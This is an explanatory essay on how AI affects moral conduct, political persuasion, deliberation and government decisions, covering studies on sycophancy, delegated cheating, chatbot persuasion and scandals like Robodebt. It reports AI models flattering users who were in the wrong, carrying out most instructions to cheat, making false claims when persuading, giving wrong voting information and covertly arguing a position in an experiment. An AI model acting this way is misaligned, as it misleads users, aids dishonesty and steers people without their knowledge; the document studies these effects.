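Human companions will also tell people when they are wrong, which chatbots often fail to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

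In one case that The Decoder reported, someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. Companies have since replaced many of the models in the study, so current rates may differ.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether this affects how people handle quarrels. They asked 800 people to remember a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. If a woman had refused to help her sister move house, for example, one version of the AI would tell her that her decision was reasonable, and the other would tell her that she had let her sister down. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

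People who had talked to the approving AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who had talked to the critical one. The effects were larger in two experiments in which participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply, with willingness to make amends 28% and 21% lower after an approving reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of the letters from people who had received approval, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those from people who had received criticism.

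These experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. A separate experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, supports this reading. One conversation with a flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. But this experiment didn't measure willingness to apologise, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

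Flattery from a person would probably do similar damage. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced those who thought an AI had written it. AI adds to the problem because it flatters more often than people do and is always available. People also like being flattered, and participants who had received approval were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions.

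### Cheating through a machine

People may also give less attention to right and wrong when a machine acts for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. A participant privately sees the result of a die roll, reports it and earns one cent per point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest player earns 35 cents on average, while one who always reports a six earns 60.

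When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and fewer of these participants chose honesty when they could get a lie with less explicit instructions. If they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. If they trained it by choosing among sets of example reports, about 50% chose the honest set. If they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

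The dial probably exaggerates the change. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups. Participants also cheated more with the example reports, where a random choice would have been honest a third of the time, than when they wrote the rules.

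Delegation to people can also make dishonesty easier. In the dice game, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for more cheating from machines than from other people. In a second game, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants told machines to declare 83% of their income on average and people to declare 85%.

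Human and machine assistants differed much more in how they responded. Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the dice game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each instruction reduced the models' cheating, while general reminders about honesty worked less well. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, someone who replaces a human assistant with software may lose a person who would have objected to cheating.

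### When AI writes the message

AI can also write what one person says to another, as it does for the art teacher who now gets fewer complaints from parents. This may make such messages kinder. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Ashish Sharma and others in which help from AI made conversations more empathic on a peer-support service for mental health.

Recipients seem to value the same words less when they know that AI wrote them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* cites a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, who found that AI can help people feel heard, but less so when its words are labelled as AI. When Cheng and colleagues varied the supposed author of a reply, readers who thought a person wrote it rated the author's moral trustworthiness about one point higher on a seven-point scale. These readers were judging an adviser, though, and might judge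 a friend who used AI more harshly, because they expect a friend to make an effort, or more kindly, because they know the friend has other reasons to care.

People don't necessarily punish others for delegating to AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could let a language model make decisions for them that affected another person's earnings. The other person treated them about as generously when they had chosen to use the model as when it had been assigned by chance. When nobody knew whether a person or the model was deciding, participants delegated about 41% of their decisions to it, and average payoffs barely changed. However, these decisions were about money, and people may mind more if someone delegates an apology.

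AI could make people's messages warmer while also making them more alike. If a hundred people used it to write apologies, each apology could be kinder than the one its sender would have written, but all could follow the same pattern. Recipients might then start to take kind wording less seriously, even from people who wrote every word themselves. To detect this, researchers would have to compare messages from many senders and follow the same recipients over time.

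### Influence or lost skill

Most of these experiments didn't measure moral deskilling, the weakening of moral judgment through reliance on AI. A man who feels justified after eight rounds of flattery has received bad advice, but he may see his mistake the next morning. Someone who turns a dial towards profit probably knows that the machine will lie, and may have chosen the dial because it spares him from saying so. Both results show that AI can change how people act on their moral judgment, but the researchers didn't retest the same people without AI after months of relying on it, so they can't tell whether the judgment itself weakens.

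Cheng and colleagues come closest to addressing the worry about attention. They found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Someone who regularly took quarrels to such an AI would get less practice at imagining the other side.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence against a lasting loss. Within two weeks of giving up AI, people were seeing more of each other, and some were asking relatives and colleagues for help again, so they evidently still knew how to do so. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer gained more from stopping, but how many minutes they spent on it each day made no difference. This could mean that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines and that breaking those routines takes more than cutting down for a day.

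All these adults had learned to make friends and settle quarrels before they had a chatbot. About three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, according to a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues. A teenager who takes most of her quarrels to one may never fully learn the skills that an adult can return to, and a two-week break would not teach them to her.

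## Does AI leave citizens better informed or easier to steer?

Suppose two voters turn against a new tax after talking to a chatbot. The first asked for evidence and got an accurate account of who would pay. The second talked to a chatbot that a campaign had set up to oppose the tax, and it made confident claims, many of them false. The first voter had good reasons for the change of mind, while the second was led without good reasons to a view the campaign had chosen. Debates about AI and elections often fail to separate whether AI changes people's minds, whether it does so by giving them reasons, and who chooses which way they change.

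### Changing minds in nine minutes

AI can change minds in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved about 9 points towards the AI's position, and about 12 points with the most persuasive version of GPT-4o. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

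Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the effect of video ads in recent campaigns.

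Lin and colleagues also tested 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025, and found effects nearly three times as large as in the United States. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump years earlier, while few had thought much about psychedelics. Participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects didn't depend on hiding this from them.

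Skilled debaters are less persuasive than AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

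### Reasons, true and false

In the 2025 experiments, telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving them information about the participant never added more than a point, although many people fear that AI will persuade voters by tailoring its message to each one's personality. Appeals to people's moral values worked less well than a bare instruction to be persuasive. When Lin and colleagues stopped their model from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Polskie Radio.

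This is partly good news, because under democratic theory, citizens should respond to evidence, but the evidence has to be sound. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

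The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models that have to keep producing claims may make false ones because they run short of true ones. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

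The debaters' results suggest that AI wins mostly by volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It apparently gave more reasons than they did, but not better ones. A voter who receives 25 claims in nine minutes can't check many, so she may think she is weighing evidence when she is mostly impressed by the amount.

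Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that persuasion by argument serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A model instructed to win an argument gives people information about only one position.

### Finishing someone's sentence

A slanted writing assistant can shift people's opinions without openly arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts leaned that way, and so did their answers to a later survey.

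Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work to 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Participants moved about half a point on a five-point scale towards the assistant's position, even when they didn't accept its text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most noticed neither the assistant's slant nor the change in their own opinions.

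Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants the suggestions were biased, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect on their opinions. Warnings have worked better in conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. One possible reason is that people in a conversation can see which claims come from the chatbot, whereas a writer reads a suggested phrase as part of her own sentence, even when it contains an argument.

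However, being wary of AI can keep people misinformed. DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT defend the consensus among academic economists against common misconceptions, so people who distrusted it were more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

People also let AI write whole statements of their opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults responded to a political proposition with a rating, notes or a paragraph. An AI used their response to write a paragraph, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of the changes were small. Many of the unedited paragraphs may have been accurate already. But if the person who asked for a paragraph misses a slant in it, her readers will take the slant for her opinion, including any legislator she sends it to.

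### Looking things up

Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want information or practical help rather than a debate. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' political messages asked for information, writing or help with documents, and many of these requests were about dealing with public institutions. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that Americans wanted political information from Claude rather than recommendations, and wanted more of it close to elections.

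Chatbots seem to inform citizens about as well as search engines do. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 British voters just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of those eligible to vote had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. In an experiment, 1,147 people then researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount, and the chatbot users finished slightly faster. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) compared ChatGPT with Google on American crime rates and vaccine safety, and also found little difference in learning.

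Luettgau and colleagues also told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing beliefs, and neither instruction changed what people learned. This need not conflict with the persuasion experiments, which measured opinions rather than knowledge. A person can move several points towards supporting a carbon tax without believing anything false about the climate. The researchers also chose at random which side the persuasive model argued, so effects in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out in the averages.

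Before the 2026 US midterm elections, chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Her report drew on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that, in the October results, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pressed.

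Results from other tests varied widely. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers.

An error about a deadline can keep someone from voting, whereas most persuasion only shifts opinions slightly. In October, 8% of American adults were consulting chatbots about the elections. If each had asked one question about how to vote, roughly one adult in 200 would have received a potentially misleading answer. Some would have checked it elsewhere, but one voter who used AI for his research told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he "felt a bit lazy for not doing more" and wasn't sure everything was correct.

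### From the laboratory to an election

In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to sit through a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more.

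During those eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The secret arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

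Five weeks into the secret campaign, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it comes up easily. They then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Those who did usually saw a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else. Even after adjusting for the people who never saw a mention, Velez and colleagues estimated the campaign's effect at only 0.068 standard deviations.

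The gap between the two methods may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended. If that effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, or roughly four times the secret campaign's effect instead of ten.

Neither method has many chances to work in everyday use. In late September 2026, six weeks before the midterms, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. People who do raise politics also tend to follow it closely, and their opinions are the hardest to change.

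Competition shrinks the effect further. Suppose a conversation with a campaign's chatbot raises support for a ballot measure by 10 points. If 5% of voters have that conversation, average support rises by 0.5 points. If 40% of that gain lasts until election day, 0.2 points remain. If the opposing campaign reaches as many people with a chatbot that is 80% as persuasive, the net gain is 0.04 points. This calculation assumes that the effects add up, which they may not, but it shows how a large laboratory effect can nearly vanish in a contested election.

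AI persuasion could still change an election result if one side had a much better model or reached far more people. A company that runs a popular chatbot also faces no opponent inside the conversation. Even if two campaigns cancel each other out in the vote count, they may have pushed many voters in opposite directions with claims those voters couldn't check, so an unchanged result is weak evidence that people formed their own judgments.

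### Who chooses the direction

In the experiments, the researchers decided what the AI would argue for, but in everyday use that choice may fall to the company that runs the chatbot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed immediately because the claims were out of place. A company could be subtler, for example by favouring some sources over others.

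In the eight-week experiment, however, people with the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than others rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade users effectively without being detected. But they tested only a change to the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train the model itself to persuade. They suggest that outsiders regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers change.

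Such audits could catch a sudden change more easily than a slant that was there from the start. They also can't settle what a neutral answer about immigration would be, or who has the right to decide that. Lazar's complaint about authority therefore applies even to a company whose chatbot never says anything false.

Groups other than large companies can also make a persuasive model. In the 2025 British experiments, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could do the same and avoid whatever safeguards the large companies have. Velez and colleagues also mention attempts to influence chatbots through the sources they draw on, in which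 case neither the company nor the user has chosen which way the chatbot steers people.

A voter can ask AI for the strongest arguments against her own position, with sources. She may change her mind as much as someone who talks to a campaign's chatbot, but she decided what to look for and can ask for the other side next. This gives her more agency only if the answers are accurate, and most people probably won't ask for arguments against their own views.

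### Drafting common ground

AI can also help groups of citizens find a position they share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with 5,734 people in Britain. It works in several steps, which Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes:

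1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether childcare should be free for everyone.
2. The AI drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. Members rank the drafts and write criticisms.
4. The AI revises the statements in response.
5. Members rank the new versions, and the group's favourite wins.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many changed their opinions afterwards, and the groups became less divided. The system wrote a draft in seconds, while a human took several minutes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*.

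The designers chose a direction here too, since they trained the AI to maximise the group's approval. That is a more democratic aim than winning an argument for one side, but people can approve of a statement because it avoids whatever divides them. Members also respond to the AI's drafts instead of to one another, so Landemore's objection to merging opinions by machine partly applies, although these participants could criticise the result. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the related argument that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which deliberation depends.

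In an earlier trial that left more of the exchange to people, Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages (*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). The person could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy.

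Progress since the Habermas Machine has been modest. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, there are many demonstrations of AI for deliberation but relatively few tests of how well it works. One later project, *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, uses existing chatbots with detailed instructions meant to limit false claims and bias, which is cheaper than training a special model. The toolkit is mainly meant to inform voters and doesn't draft a common position for them.

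People may also avoid discussions that use AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described tasks in a citizens' discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, to 1,850 Germans and randomly varied whether a person or an AI would do them. When an AI did the task, respondents were about 0.15 standard deviations less willing to take part and expected a lower-quality discussion. They particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which researchers think it does best, but minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking.

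Experience might reduce the reluctance, since the respondents were only imagining these discussions, while the British participants had tried the Habermas Machine and liked what it produced. But people decide whether to join before they have that experience. The penalty was small on average and came mostly from people who saw few benefits or large risks in AI, while those with favourable views showed little or none. An assembly that used AI could therefore attract too few sceptics, which would matter most if it were discussing AI.

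## Can decisions made with AI be challenged and accepted?

People who distrust AI can avoid a citizens' assembly that uses it, but they still have to deal with the tax office. If a government office wrongly accuses them of fraud, their agency depends on getting the decision reversed. Governments in the Netherlands and Australia used software to pursue benefit claimants on a large scale in the 2010s, and both are still compensating people for the mistakes.

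### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authorities added in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of errors. The model adjusted itself as it processed more cases. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave foreigners higher risk scores. The authorities investigated the parents it selected and suspended their benefits. The officials handling these cases couldn't see what had produced a score. When parents asked which document was wrong or missing, they often got no answer.

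A family could have to repay all the childcare benefit it had received because of a missing signature or a late payment. The University of Antwerp puts the average demand at €27,500 to €30,000, which parents had to pay all at once. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that such demands continued until 2019. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

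Software did only part of the damage. Amnesty International calls the risk model a small but important part of the scandal. According to the Antwerp account, a separate algorithm was extremely accurate at finding mistakes, and it produced the first large group of victims because the law tolerated no mistakes. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud checks, which gave them a reason to reclaim benefits whether or not the accusations were true. A better model might only have found more missing signatures, so parents needed a way to challenge the zero-tolerance rule as well as their risk scores.

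In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a civil servant, urged ministers to compensate the victims, but they ignored her. The scandal became public in 2018, after parents, lawyers, journalists, politicians and the National Ombudsman raised the alarm. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020, and the government fell the next month. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024).

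Repayment has been generous but slow. By February 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million of debts, most of them owed by victims of the scandal (NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024)). It finished assessing more than 69,000 applications for compensation at the end of 2025, according to a progress report to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Recognised victims received an average of about €40,400 and a total of more than €1.7 billion, according to the government's answers to the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). That implies roughly 42,000 recipients.

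Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to offer everyone entitled to it a final settlement by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims settles about 300 a month and needs to settle at least 675. In February 2026, thousands of parents received letters telling them to repay, with interest, other debts that the government had frozen in 2021 (DutchNews.nl's *Families in tax office scandal “shocked” by repayment demands* (2026)). A court in The Hague has ruled that the state is liable for harm to one victim's children, and van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the judgment in parliament on 3 December in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

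The government also seems to have compensated many parents who weren't entitled to it, at least 20,000 according to the newspaper NRC (NL Times, 2026). Officials had assumed that their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had received no letter. The ministry replied that it couldn't tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. An agency that keeps poor records of its decisions may therefore be unable to correct them accurately even when it tries.

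### The ruling against SyRI

A Dutch court stopped another risk-scoring system much sooner. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined government records on people's work, taxes, homes, property and benefits to look for signs of fraud. It gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less likely ones, and flagged people whose total passed a cut-off, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). One possible sign was a benefit claimant who rented several garages and registered several vehicles within a short time. A flag could lead to a desk check, a house visit or a hearing about sanctions (Universiteit Leiden, 2020).

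The government did not tell people it had flagged them, though they could ask. It had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. A coalition of civil rights groups and two individuals sued in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union federation later joined them. In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life and had no binding effect.

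The judges accepted that benefit fraud was costly and that the state could link files to fight it. They objected that the law didn't explain which facts raised a person's risk or how the model worked, so the judges couldn't see how people could defend themselves. The government had pointed out that analysts checked the results for errors before anyone was reported, but the court found this check insufficient because nobody outside could see how the analysts made the final selection.

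This decision came about six years after SyRI's legal basis took effect and less than two years after the lawsuit began. The claimants could challenge the law itself without first proving that SyRI had accused an innocent person. Parents in the childcare scandal mostly had to fight individual demands for money from an agency that wouldn't tell them what they had supposedly done wrong. The SyRI claimants sued to stop the system, so their case did not lead to a compensation scheme like the one for parents.

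### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that compared welfare payments with tax records and sent people bills for supposed overpayments. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year credited her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden income while on benefits. To show that she hadn't, she might have to find payslips several years old.

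The scheme ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019, according to The Conversation. Some individual appeals succeeded early. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. His ruling was unpublished and set no binding precedent. The government didn't appeal against it and kept using the method for more than two years. A court ruling and a class action forced it to stop and settle.

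The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that about 450,000 people joined the class action. The government cancelled A$1.76 billion in debts, including A$751 million that it had already collected and had to repay, and paid a further A$112 million. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, linked the scheme to at least three suicides. It also found that some senior officials knew the scheme was probably unlawful and covered this up, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*.

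The commission's findings led to an appeal against the first settlement and another A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

Robodebt and the childcare scandal support only a weak form of the view that institutions correct themselves. Courts, journalists and parliaments eventually prevailed, and a government fell. But staff and tribunals had identified the problems years earlier and been unable to stop them, and compensation cannot restore the years that children spent away from home.

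### Simple systems and present models

Present language models can read a claimant's letters, question her and write the decision. Earlier systems did less. Robodebt's central mistake was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. The Dutch state described SyRI's model as a simple decision tree. Even the childcare model, which learned from data, only scored forms.

Robodebt's simplicity helped its victims in court. The same faulty rule produced their debts, so one legal argument could overturn hundreds of thousands of them. A language model might misjudge one claimant because of a clumsy translation and another because of an unusual family arrangement. Both would have good grounds for appeal, but they would find it harder to sue together.

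Language models can give reasons where the tax office gave none, but those reasons may not reflect what actually produced the decision. A claimant who is told that the agency doubts her address can send a lease, but she might still be refused if something else caused the decision. A better check, which Lazar suggests, is to change one detail and see whether the decision changes.

Outsiders can challenge decisions made with AI if they have access to the system. After months of negotiation, Lighthouse Reports obtained the machine-learning model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients, and showed by experiment that its scores systematically cast suspicion on vulnerable groups. Even with access, such problems would be harder to find if several AI agents handled a case together. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) explore a welfare scenario in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* in which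 interacting agents come to score people implicitly. They define such effects as ones that can't be deduced from any single component, so testing each agent separately could miss them.

### Drafting, advising and deciding

Governments now use AI mostly to draft text that a person adopts as their own, or to advise a person with a score, summary or recommendation. AI makes the decision itself when its output will take effect unless somebody intervenes. If a judge signs an AI-written ruling without reading it, the software has made the decision, however the court's rules describe its role.

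In 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They told the Senate that October that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. Lawyers caught the errors because they could read the rulings and look up the cases. A claimant who receives a refusal without reasons can't check it in this way.

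Governments are also testing AI in lawmaking or planning to use it there. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft and revise legislation. British officials tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and found that it identified nearly the same themes as people did. Albania's government planned to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, these assistants would transcribe sessions, summarise what members had missed and suggest responses during debates.

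Albania also promised to let AI do more than advise. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. The appointment was largely symbolic because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, according to the law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

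Diella has not visibly taken over any tenders. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reported in February that it was technically still a chatbot and that there was no public evidence of it making decisions. The actor Anila Bisha was suing the government for €1 million, saying she had licensed her face and voice for the chatbot but not for a minister. The government rejects her claim.

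Prosecutors are also investigating the agency that developed Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had been indicted by August, and the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. But even though Diella can't take bribes, it offers little protection against corruption if the people who run it can.

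Rama has since scaled back the promise. Presenting a new procurement system in late 2026, he said that work on it was about to begin and that Diella would support every step, from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, adds that humans will still make the decisions. Diella would therefore be an adviser, but a company that loses a tender will still need to know how much the official who signed the decision relied on Diella.

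### What people accept

Researchers have tested whether people regard AI decisions as legitimate by describing decisions to them and varying the details. In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) found that people's judgments depended on how important the decision was. Human involvement made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate, most of all in high-stakes areas such as parole, policing and healthcare. This held even when respondents learned that the system was likely to make significant errors. Errors also damaged the standing of human decision-makers more than that of algorithms.

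Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich found something similar in politics when they asked Germans about different ways to set the EU budget (*Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, 2020). Respondents thought the existing system gave citizens the most say, but they rated its process and results no better than those of a system where AI made proposals and politicians decided. They considered letting AI decide alone less legitimate.

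*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports that people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough.

The outcome of a decision also affects how fair people think it is. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) told online workers that an algorithm had either granted or refused them a qualification. Those who got it rated the algorithm as fairer, and this effect was larger than the effect of telling people that the algorithm was heavily biased against certain groups.

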